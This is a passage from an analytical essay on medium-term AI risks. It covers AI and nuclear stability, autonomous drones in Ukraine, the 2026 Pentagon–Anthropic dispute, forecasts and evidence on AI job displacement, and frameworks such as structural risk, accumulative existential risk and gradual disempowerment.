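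Deterring a surprise attack can conflict with avoiding an accidental war. The surest way to deter a surprise attack is to make retaliation automatic, but then one false alarm during a crisis could start a war. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a system that would launch missiles by itself if it lost contact with them. They instead chose one that passed launch authority to commanders in the field, which kept a human in the decision. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack that was not happening.

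Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, held in May and June 2017 for specialists in nuclear security and AI. They looked ahead to 2040 and considered several ways AI might develop. If progress stalled, nuclear strategy would stay roughly as it was, while superintelligence would save or destroy humanity and nuclear weapons would hardly matter. They concentrated instead on AI that had advanced a great deal but was still fallible and worse than people at some things. This is what others call medium-term AI, though Geist and Lohn chose it because the two extremes left nuclear planners little to study, not because they wanted to reconcile presentists and futurists.

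The main example is the mobile missile launcher. Russia and China put missiles on vehicles so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them all at once. AI that combined satellite images with other data might track the launchers, but a launcher can still drive away while the attacker's missile is in the air. If it travels at speed *s* for time *t*, it can be anywhere in a circle of radius *st*. A warhead that destroys everything within a distance *r* covers a smaller circle, so the attacker needs at least (*st*/*r*)² warheads. In an invented case where the launcher moves at 30 kilometres an hour, the missile takes ten minutes to arrive and each warhead has a radius of 3 kilometres, the launcher can get up to 5 kilometres away. The attacker then needs at least three warheads, and more in practice because the circles have to overlap. If the flight takes three minutes, the launcher can get only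 1.5 kilometres away and one warhead is enough.

Geist and Lohn report the same pattern from RAND's much more detailed model. An attacker would need three large warheads, or five smaller ones, if it fired them from submarines with a flight time of ten minutes. It would need only one or two if it used cruise missiles fired from nearby. From very close range, even conventional weapons might be enough, and a threat to use them is far more credible. Better AI therefore cannot make a disarming strike practical unless the attacker also moves its weapons close to the launchers. Inspectors cannot easily check what an algorithm can do, but states could verify an arms control agreement to keep certain weapons a certain distance away.

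An AI system for finding missile launchers can be dangerous even if it does not work. If Russia's leaders believe that the United States can find their launchers, they have a reason to build more missiles or to fire early in a crisis. Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly works might be worse than one that does. They cite Status-6, an autonomous underwater nuclear drone that Russia revealed in 2015. It has to steer itself around enemy defences because radio signals do not carry well underwater. Russia built it because it feared for its deterrent, and probably meant it as a way to retaliate after an American first strike, but many in the West saw it as a doomsday weapon.

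Their other example is an AI adviser that beats officers in war games. Leaders might come to see it as at least as good as a human adviser and trust it in a real crisis without good reason. No two nuclear-armed sides have ever fought a nuclear war, so the program would have no real cases to learn from. It would also face an enemy trying to fool it, unlike a navigation app, whose users all want it to work. An enemy might be tempted to strike if it believed, even wrongly, that the program would misread a certain pattern of launches as harmless. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, a shorter article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Lohn and Geist (2018) stress that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

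The participants disagreed about nearly all of this. Some thought the technical problems were too hard for AI to matter much by 2040. Others wanted to keep it out of nuclear decisions altogether. A third group thought everything depended on how easily an enemy could deceive AI. Such deception might be reassuring if it let states hide their launchers again. The participants agreed that the riskiest time would come just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its faults. If that happened in peacetime, developers might have time to correct the faults before a crisis. Eventually AI might make fewer mistakes than people and so add to stability. Geist and Lohn thus reached the same conclusion about peace as Baum, but their argument is stronger because it does not depend on officers' attitudes.

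Later work extends the same worry to submarines, which matter to deterrence because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. This would bring about a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve new American missile submarines had made its first deployment. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it comes from a company that sells AI. Still, it shows how AI could disturb first-strike stability without being part of any weapon, by speeding up research on how to find hidden weapons.

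Geist and Lohn set superintelligence aside because nuclear strategy would be pointless once it existed. This leaves a gap in their reasoning, because a government that thought a rival was about to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to interfere first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss deterrence between AI powers in these circumstances. As Pruet and colleagues summarise it, they argue that one state's dominance, or its loss of control over its own AI, would threaten the others so severely that the world needs a new security regime. A lead in AI research could then provoke rivals before it produced superintelligence, just as the system for tracking launchers could provoke them before it worked. This is the best reason for a futurist to care about relations between states in the medium term, and Baum only hints at it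 in his remark about arms races.

Researchers have been slow to study this middle ground. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study of military AI commissioned by the British government, found that most research so far had dealt with battlefield tactics or with non-military subjects such as AI safety. Parson had described a similar pattern five years earlier. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Black, 2026) has since brought the subjects together. It goes beyond the usual debate about lethal autonomous weapons to consider whether AI favours attack over defence, whether it spreads military power to more states and armed groups, and how an escalating race for AGI could affect peace.

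### What jamming did to the human in the loop

Baum expected autonomous weapons to become more acceptable as they became better at distinguishing legitimate targets from others. In Ukraine, the pressure to use them has had a different source. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker claimed to have fielded a fully autonomous weapon, the Saker Scout drone, according to *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024). A drone that can attack by itself may still be under human control most of the time.

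According to the Belfer Center, armies want fully autonomous drones because they don't need a link to an operator, which enemies can jam. Since late summer 2024, jamming and false navigation signals have made drones in Ukraine less effective. Semi-autonomous drones suffer badly because they rely on that link, which makes full autonomy more urgent. Sterbenz and Trager wrote in 2019 that weapons might become more autonomous as enemies learned to interrupt communications.

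An army under this pressure has a reason to let software decide when to fire once the software is accurate enough to be useful, even if it can't yet tell a soldier from a farmer. Near-term AI is sufficient for that. The war has therefore brought forward a problem that Baum placed partly in the medium term, and has made accuracy matter less to the choice to delegate than he supposed.

The Belfer Center thinks the United States is unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons against a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because escalation would be so dangerous and nobody fully understands how advanced models reach their outputs. It expects American leaders to confine autonomous systems to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying advanced mines. If so, fear of a strong enemy would restrain both sides even in a serious confrontation, and Schuette's choice between 6 and 8 December would be too simple.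 A state already fighting for survival has much less to lose by using autonomous weapons than two nuclear powers trying to avoid a war.

In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert says that the leading military powers are losing interest in agreed limits, and he puts his hopes in middle-sized powers. He quotes the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality" in September 2025, and connects this attitude with American campaigns abroad since then, including one in Iran. That fits Baum's view that caution needs peace. But by Hiebert's account the attitude changed before those campaigns, which suggests that a government's politics can end restraint even without an attack like Pearl Harbor.

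### The Pentagon and Anthropic

*Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for 'arrogance,' and that's illegal* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, describes a dispute that year between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on military use of AI. Anthropic would not allow the military unrestricted use of its technology, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February, President Trump and Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, the government labelled it a supply chain risk, and Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued in March.

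Two courts have since ruled on different parts of the dispute. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and that it could not articulate a reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. Under her order, the Pentagon may stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but the government may not use the dispute to make other agencies and contractors cut ties with the company.

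Anthropic had brought a narrower case in Washington over another rule that the Pentagon was using against it, and lost. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported the ruling on 25 September. The judges were divided, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, but the majority held that national security justified keeping Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

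The dispute bears on Baum's expectations in two ways, although neither court was deciding whether limits on autonomous weapons are wise. First, he hoped that armed forces would speak up for safety, but here the supplier wanted the limits and the Pentagon's political leaders wanted them removed. Second, the government's lawyers told Lin in 2026 that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the military to evaluate as it would a piece of hardware, and they offered this as a reason to distrust the company that had asked for caution. JASON had earlier cited nearly the same fact as a reason for caution about using deep learning in weapons.

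The quarrel was also about Claude, a general-purpose model that Anthropic sells to ordinary businesses. In 2017 JASON could say that the military's autonomous machines had nothing to do with AGI, because rule-following sentries were separate from research on general intelligence. Pruet and colleagues find that the boundary between specialised and general systems is blurring as general models take over more functions. When the Pentagon wants models that their developers regard as steps towards AGI, military AI connects the camps through the technology as well as through rivalry between states. On this point, events since 2020 support Baum's suggestion more strongly than the evidence he had then.

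### The same measures, for different reasons

The two camps were both concerned with military AI but proposed different responses. *Autonomous weapon systems* (Ruhl, 2022) describes public campaigns that focused on humanitarian harm and sought a formal international ban. Ruhl himself worried that faster decisions, complex systems and too much trust in machines could help start a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one. He thought the campaigns neglected this danger, and recommended research and confidence-building measures (practical steps that make rivals less suspicious of each other) among the few states most likely to build the weapons.

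These proposals can conflict. A ban is meant to stop states from having the weapons, whereas confidence-building measures assume that states will have them and try to prevent accidents. A campaigner could fairly complain that such measures make the weapons respectable. Ruhl answers that they are more likely to work than a ban. The great powers' declining interest in any limits gives him some support, although governments that reject a ban may reject milder agreements too.

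People's reasons also do not always match their camp. Horowitz says that the typical AI safety researcher in Silicon Valley who worries about autonomous weapons is probably worried about a machine deciding who lives and who dies. Baum would call most of these researchers futurists, yet their worry is the campaigners' objection from dignity. Amodei is also concerned about mass surveillance, a standard presentist subject. Comparing measures with reasons is therefore more useful than comparing them with camps.

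| Measure | Unlawful harm to civilians | Human dignity | Escalation between states | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate targeting | Reduces it | Leaves the objection untouched | Could make strikes more tempting | Little effect |
| Ban on autonomous weapons that attack people | Reduces it | Answers the objection | Leaves submarine tracking and AI advisers alone | Covers only these weapons |
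| Certification before purchase | Reduces it | Leaves the objection untouched | Helps if tests include an enemy's tricks | Helps to find faults early |
| Agreed distances between weapons and missile launchers | No effect | No effect | Reduces it | No effect |
| Human approval of each attack | Reduces it if the person has time to check | Answers most of the objection | Slows events down | Keeps a person able to stop the weapon |

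Requiring a human to approve each attack is the only measure that at least partly addresses all four reasons, so a coalition of both camps would have its best chance with that requirement. A power that is at peace and has secure communications could comply with little difficulty. But an army whose enemy is jamming its signals would have to give up attacks by any drone that has lost its link, because nobody could approve them.

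## Job loss and the labour market

Writers on AI have variously placed job loss in the present, the medium term and the long term. In 2018 Baum listed "disruptions to labor markets" among the concerns of presentists. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh put "wide-scale loss of jobs" in the long term, separate from superintelligence, in a passage that *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* quotes. Parson and colleagues put "livelihood displacement" in the medium term, though it had already begun. Both Parson's paper and *Bridging* cite the same forecast, by two Oxford researchers, of how many jobs computers could take over. They probably place job loss in different periods because the term can mean three things.

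### Tasks, occupations and the need for human work

In the mildest kind of job loss, software takes over some of the tasks in a job. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) gives the example of AI that does half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer. This is plainly near-term. Futurism's *Task Masters* reports a poll of 2,000 American adults by Epoch AI and Ipsos. Among full-time workers, 20 per cent said AI had taken over tasks they used to do, and 15 per cent said it had created new ones. The poll can't support Futurism's conclusion that AI was displacing workers faster than it was helping them, because someone who hands a tedious task to software may simply get more done.

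Job loss is more serious when employers need fewer people in a particular occupation. The economist James Bessen called this the real challenge in evidence to the Canadian parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He expected many people to have to change occupation, learn new skills or move house, all of which is costly, but he did not expect mass unemployment in the next couple of decades.

Automating tasks can either reduce or increase the number of jobs. Suppose AI lets each worker produce *A* times as much, and the price of the work falls in proportion. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by about *e* per cent. Employment is then multiplied by

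*A*ᵉ⁻¹.

If output per worker doubles and *e* is 0.5, about 29 per cent of the jobs disappear. If *e* is 1.5, employment grows by about 41 per cent. These elasticities are invented, and real ones are hard to know in advance. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) doubts that firms would become twice as litigious if legal services cost half as much. He also quotes the economist David Autor, who thinks demand for healthcare, education and computer code is almost limitless.

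Automation can change an occupation's pay in ways that a count of lost jobs doesn't show. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations. Inventory work became easier to get into and paid less, while accounting work became more specialised and paid more.

In the extreme case, the economy has little need for human work of any kind. The formula no longer applies, because it multiplies what each worker can do and there are no workers left. Baum noted that the most widespread job loss may require AGI, which would make it long-term by his definition. He quoted the writer Martin Ford, who found it hard to imagine what work would remain for even the most capable people if machines could match their ability to think and conceive new ideas.

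The three classifications are now easier to reconcile. Baum's presentists worried about tasks and occupations. Parson and colleagues meant displacement in many occupations at once, with people still in charge. "Wide-scale loss of jobs" could mean either this broader displacement or the extreme case, so it can't be assigned to a single period.

### Forty-seven per cent of American jobs

Both papers cited *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), a forecast of which American occupations computers could take over within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne argued that machines could learn almost any task from enough data, except tasks limited by three engineering bottlenecks: perceiving and handling irregular objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence.

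They labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers. They then trained a program to predict these labels from the skills each occupation requires, using a US Department of Labor database, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Occupations with a probability above 70 per cent counted as high-risk, and these employed about 47 per cent of American workers.

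The economic model behind this figure is less alarming than the figure. Output is

*Q* = (*L*ₛ + *C*)¹⁻ᵇ *L*ₙᵇ

where *L*ₛ is labour on tasks that computers can do, *C* is computers, *L*ₙ is labour on all other tasks, and *b* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much those other tasks matter. The formula adds *L*ₛ and *C* together, so computers can replace that labour completely. As they get cheaper, workers move to the other tasks. But unless *b* is zero, output falls to nothing when *L*ₙ does, however many computers there are. The model therefore assumes that the economy always needs people, and the 47 per cent was never a forecast of unemployment. It still encouraged radical proposals. According to the New Statesman, one of the chief architects of Finland's trial of a basic income in 2017 and 2018 cited the study.

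The forecast has had mixed results. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, found that employment of insurance underwriters, the occupation rated most at risk, had grown by 16.4 per cent since 2013, while employment of recreational therapists, rated least at risk, had fallen by 8.9 per cent. Across all occupations, those with higher risk scores tended to have worse job growth, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation. The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost to robots and artificial intelligence?* describes a test that compared the scores with an older theory, that computers replace routine work. The older theory better explained American job changes from 2013 to 2018, and adding the risk scores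 did not improve the explanation.

Similar measures do somewhat better over longer periods and in more countries. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* looked at 21 countries over about a decade. Total employment grew in all of them, but by only 6 per cent in high-risk jobs, compared with 18 per cent in low-risk ones. Frey and Osborne's ranking therefore seems to have some predictive value, though high-risk jobs mostly grew more slowly rather than collapsing. Their "decade or two" runs until 2033, so it is too early to call the forecast a failure.

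The bottlenecks to automation that Frey and Osborne identified have proved the least accurate part of their study. They rated a dishwasher as easier to automate than a public relations specialist, whose work needs more social intelligence. Language models can now draft press releases, but restaurants still employ people to wash dishes. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites a study of how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. That study found writing, programming, sales and customer service among the work most exposed to AI, although Frey and Osborne had rated many of these occupations as fairly safe.

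### What AI practitioners expected

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee studied the more extreme possibilities for job loss, which earlier research had mostly ignored. In summer 2018 they approached people at random at three AI conferences, two in Stockholm and one in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses, 45 of them from the Prague conference, which was devoted to human-level AI.

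They asked what share of the tasks people are paid to do AI could perform at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was about 22 per cent for existing AI, 40 per cent in five years and 60 per cent in ten. They also asked how long it would take to reach certain shares, either with many narrow systems between them or with one broadly capable system. The medians, in years from 2018, were these:

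| Share of paid tasks AI could do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, many narrow systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90 per cent, many narrow systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 per cent, one broad system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99 per cent, many narrow systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99 per cent, one broad system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Respondents thought narrow systems could do 90 per cent of tasks well before a single general system could. At 99 per cent, the median dates for an even chance are the same. This suggests that practitioners did not expect AI to do almost everything until it was close to general, which supports Baum's point. The support is weak, because combining the respondents' full forecasts leaves a gap of about six years even at 99 per cent.

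The published version, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), stresses the left-hand column. It argues that if there is a 10 per cent chance that AI could do 90 per cent of paid tasks within ten years, people who study the future of work should prepare for it. Its abstract also gives a 10 per cent chance that AI could do 99 per cent of paid tasks within 15 years, whereas the earlier version gives 25 years. The earlier table uses 15 years for one broad system that could do 90 per cent of tasks, so the abstract's 15-year figure is best treated with caution.

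These forecasts are even harder to check than Frey and Osborne's. The survey covered what AI would be able to do, which may be far more than employers choose to use it for, and nobody measures the share of all paid tasks that AI can do. The nearest substitutes give very different results. Tawil describes GDPval, an OpenAI test of office and professional tasks that take a person seven hours on average. On a sample of 220 of them, expert judges rated the answers of a model released in March 2026 as good as or better than a professional's 83 per cent of the time. In the same month, the best system on the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects that take people several days, matched human quality on 4.17 per cent of them. Both results are several months old and the field moves fast, but the gap between them shows how much any estimate of the tasks AI can do depends on whether someone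 has first divided the work into well-defined pieces.

### The youngest workers

Some of the clearest signs of displacement are among people at the start of their careers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American firms, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They controlled for how each firm was doing, so that a slump at one company would not look like an effect of AI. Tawil reports that, in their November 2025 results, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other work since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while older workers had seen no such change.

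Broady and colleagues looked at whole occupations, using official US employment and wage figures for 2019 to 2024, and found no such decline. Employment and wages both grew in the occupations where people can use AI most. Employment did worse in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk than in low-risk ones, but wages rose in every group. Broady and colleagues conclude that scores like these are better at indicating which jobs will change than which will disappear.

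Both results could be right. If people aged 22 to 25 held a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 16 per cent fall in their employment would reduce the total by only 1.6 per cent, and hiring a few more older workers would hide it. Firms that let AI do junior work may also keep their experienced staff busy for some years. The Chicago figures stop in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, so they provide little evidence about the newest systems.

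The Stanford result has a weakness too. In late 2022 a hiring boom was also ending and interest rates were rising, which may have hurt young applicants more in some occupations than in others, even within one firm. Two British figures on vacancies also don't separate the effect of AI from the general state of the economy. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) cites one job site that recorded a 32 per cent fall in entry-level roles between ChatGPT's launch and June 2025, and another that recorded a 33 per cent drop in graduate vacancies in a year.

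Layoffs are more recent evidence, but harder to interpret. American employers announced 83,387 job cuts in April 2026 and 300,749 in the first four months of the year, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose figures Broady and colleagues cite. Challenger suggests that even where AI is not replacing technology workers, companies are spending on AI the money that would have paid them. Brookings gives the example of Meta, which laid off 8,000 people in May and said it was turning to AI. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres has cut jobs because of AI, whether or not AI can do their work. Such cuts are stronger evidence of investment in AI than of automation, and companies could reverse them if the investment disappoints.

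Displacement may also be hard to see while the economy is growing. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation come in the first year of recessions. Firms may adopt the technology gradually and dismiss people only when sales fall. If so, stable employment in good years is little reassurance, and the first clear evidence of displacement might come too late for anyone to prepare.

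### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts opinion on AI and work into three groups. One group, the alarmed, expects AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within about a decade. Their argument holds only if AI can do most of the work, employers adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs appear. Tawil illustrates the last point with four cashiers replaced by four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Each remaining employee is more productive, but shoppers don't buy more groceries as a result.

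Some people think this will take several decades. They argue that AI still fails at long and complex work, makes errors that are hard to predict, and is slow to fit into organisations. If a model is right 99 per cent of the time but nobody knows which answers are wrong, somebody may have to check them all. For comparison, factories took more than forty years to reorganise around electricity.

People excited about AI expect it to create more work than it destroys, because cheaper services leave people with money to spend on other things and make new kinds of business possible. Tawil cites a study in which Finnish firms that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased their employment by 23 per cent, as they used it to make new products. These firms may have been growing anyway, and they may have taken business from rivals, so the study is better evidence about individual firms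 than about a whole economy.

The alarmed and the patient disagree mainly about speed, which affects the kind of job loss people face. An occupation that shrinks over thirty years can do so largely through retirement, but if it shrinks by the same amount in five, many people in mid-career have to find other work at once. Slow change would look like the familiar displacement that Bessen described, while fast change across many occupations would be what Parson and colleagues had in mind.

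HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports forecasts that nearly 200 economists, AI professionals and other experts gave in 2026. Losing 10 million people would shrink the American labour force by about 6 per cent, which would be a severe shock, but most people would still be working.

### Whether job loss united the camps

People from both camps did discuss job loss. Tawil's alarmed group includes Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Senator Bernie Sanders, whose office warned that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs in ten years. *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat* (2025), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, discusses forecasts by people whom Baum would call futurists, though it adds that AI companies need customers to believe their products can replace labour. The same year, the European think tank CFG called labour disruption a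 "plausible near-term scenario". Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh had classed the topic as long-term six years earlier, but it now seemed urgent to people who advised governments.

But a new division opened over whether the disruption was coming. ARI (2025) contrasts technologists' "grand predictions" with economists' "gradualist assumptions". Some doubters, such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, are close to the presentists of 2016. Their book *The AI Con* denies that AI will even make people's jobs easier. Someone who believes that has no reason to join a campaign against mass unemployment, and may see the campaign as free advertising for AI companies.

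People who expect large job losses worry for different reasons. Labour scholars mostly ask what AI will do to wages, inequality and workers' bargaining power. Others fear that people will lose their influence over society once nobody needs their work, which later writers call gradual disempowerment. Both fears assume that people have bargaining power because others need their work. A strike works because the employer needs the people who walk out, and a union whose members are easy to replace has little to bargain with. Those who worry about influence apply the same reasoning to governments, which have depended on their citizens' work and taxes. Bargaining power therefore links the two groups more strongly than unemployment does, since it can weaken long before anyone loses a job.

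This common basis supports some common policies while most people still have work. Tawil thinks all three of his groups could agree on collecting better data, and on trials of training and wage insurance, which gives displaced workers some of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. If it paid half the difference, someone who went from $60,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $10,000. Someone who found no job would receive nothing, so wage insurance suits displacement from particular occupations. Like retraining, it would be useless in an economy that no longer needs workers.

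The British public already favours stronger measures. In April 2026, King's College London commissioned surveys of 2,000 adults and separate samples of young people, students and employers. Among the adults, 57 per cent thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it created. Guaranteed retraining had 53 per cent support, as did a tax on companies that replace workers with AI to pay for it. Close regulation of AI companies, even if it slowed development, had 66 per cent support. The university's fuller report, *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), found that 59 per cent expected companies to spend their savings on more AI, while 15 per cent expected them to hire people for new roles.

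People were less worried about their own jobs, with 55 per cent of workers in the same survey not worried about AI replacing theirs. In a 2025 survey of 20,262 American workers by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, most put the chance of losing their current job to automation within five years at 10 per cent or less. Support for costly measures may be weaker than it looks, because many people seem to expect that other workers will need them.

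The two groups differ most over a basic income. For someone mainly concerned with poverty and inequality, a generous payment financed by taxing AI companies could solve most of the problem. It does much less for someone worried about influence, since people who live on the payment depend on whoever controls it and can't go on strike if it is cut. That person would want people to own part of the AI or have a secure say in how governments and companies use it, and might want to slow automation until that happened. A labour economist who expects AI to raise most people's wages would think the delay hurt the workers it was meant to protect.

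## Later categories that sort by type of harm instead of time

Much of the disagreement about jobs was about what kind of harm to fear, and only partly about when it would come. Other writers on AI start from the kind of harm or its cause. Five of their concepts cover much of what Baum and Parson assigned to the medium term, and four of the five don't use a middle period.

### Changes that nobody can undo

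The oldest of the five is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used the term in 2016 for AI that would change the world at least as much as farming or industrialisation did. His definition leaves open how intelligent the AI is and when it will arrive. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared his definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous. One of the four covered AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which is the same idea as medium-term AI.

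Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own definition depends on whether people could reverse the change. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable and well funded. Electricity meets this standard because getting rid of it now would probably kill a great many people. They distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one area of life, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important areas, as electricity did, and tends to raise productivity throughout the economy. Radically transformative AI changes the whole course of human welfare, as farming and industry did. AI need not pass through these levels in order, so a radical change could come without a smaller one beforehand as a warning.

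Baum had considered defining long-term AI by its large, transformative effects, but rejected the idea because the words were too vague. The three levels are an improvement because permanence is easier to argue about than size, but the lowest level still includes too much. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the QWERTY keyboard, a layout from 1878 that the world can no longer easily abandon. The layout is a practically irreversible change in one domain, but hardly anyone would compare it to nuclear weapons.

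The levels include both near-term and long-term AI. Narrowly transformative AI could already exist, while radically transformative AI could be AGI. The two schemes treat mass surveillance differently. The software for it was available in 2019, so it is near-term by Baum's definition. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of it, without any technical advance, could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, but that this depends more on politics than on technology.

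Sorting by permanence also leaves out some harms. In a footnote, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems, arguing that such bias is reversible because humanity has made much progress against it over the past century. Whittlestone's paper with Prunkl had suggested that present algorithms might make inequality permanent. If they do, some of the harm that Crawford complained about belongs in the scheme.

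### Blaming the slope for the avalanche

In February 2019, the same month Parson and colleagues published their definition, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed the idea of structural risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone intends harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Structural risk comes from how AI changes people's incentives, or how existing incentives shape AI, and it can arise even when nobody intends harm and every system works as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

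An example shows why this matters for policy. Suppose five companies compete, and each has a 20 per cent chance of skipping a vital safety test for fear of falling behind. The chance that at least one skips it is about 67 per cent. Ensuring that one company always runs the test lowers this only to 59 per cent, while halving the pressure on all five lowers it to 41 per cent.

Their best example is a crash in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to have prevented the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, while Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the project.

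Under Baum's definition, the crash is a near-term problem, like other problems with self-driving cars. Zwetsloot and Dafoe group it with competition in autonomous weapons, because in both cases someone who fears losing gives up safety. Their grouping is more useful here because the lesson of the crash applies to AI of any period.

However, structural risk has no clear boundaries. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a colleague, describes it as a perspective that analysts can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The Uber crash, for example, can be seen as structural but was also partly an accident. Whittlestone's co-author later decided that the abstraction was mostly confusing, and that it was enough to remember that things go wrong through malice, incompetence, incentives or some mixture of them.

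That is a reasonable verdict on structural risk as a category, but the method behind the category is still useful. It closely resembles the UCLA group's advice to study the people and organisations that make decisions about AI. Parson and colleagues proposed that method for studying a middle period, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe applied it to a car crash that had already happened.

### Collapse, and decline without collapse

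Writers on existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) have usually imagined a sudden disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined 2040 in which fake media have ruined public debate, criminals hijack household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that nobody trusts cannot organise a joint response, so regional conflicts grow into wars. Almost all of these harms are ones that concern presentists, and together they lead to the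 kind of catastrophe that futurists fear. She therefore argues that the accumulative view can reconcile the two outlooks. Baum had looked for a period that both camps would find important, but Kasirzadeh links the camps by showing how present harms could cause the final disaster, so they need not agree on which period matters.

Whether harms accumulate depends on how fast society repairs them. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than its resilience, which starts at 100 units. If AI removes 10 units a year and repairs restore 8, resilience falls to 60 after 20 years, and a shock of 70 that the society could have survived at the start would now destroy it. If repairs restore all 10 units each year, resilience stays at 100.

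Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes things worse and leaves out the voters, unions and governments that would push back. The objection is slightly unfair, because she allows for local recoveries and expects repair to get harder as damage builds up. But she doesn't estimate when repair would fail or where the critical thresholds lie. She also uses the COVID-19 pandemic to show that a modern crisis can spread much further than the collapse of an ancient civilisation. The pandemic is good evidence of how quickly a crisis can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent.

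Her definition also leaves out a bad future that lasts. Parson and colleagues listed more durable totalitarianism among the medium-term dangers. A dictatorship that AI had made almost impossible to overthrow would be dangerous because it might never collapse.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that includes this case. They argue that people keep economies, cultures and states working roughly in their favour in two ways: deliberately, through votes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, and unintentionally, because these institutions need people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of America's national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent of the economy, so firms must satisfy people to make money. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AI can replace people in all these roles, institutions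 lose much of their reason to serve them. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens.

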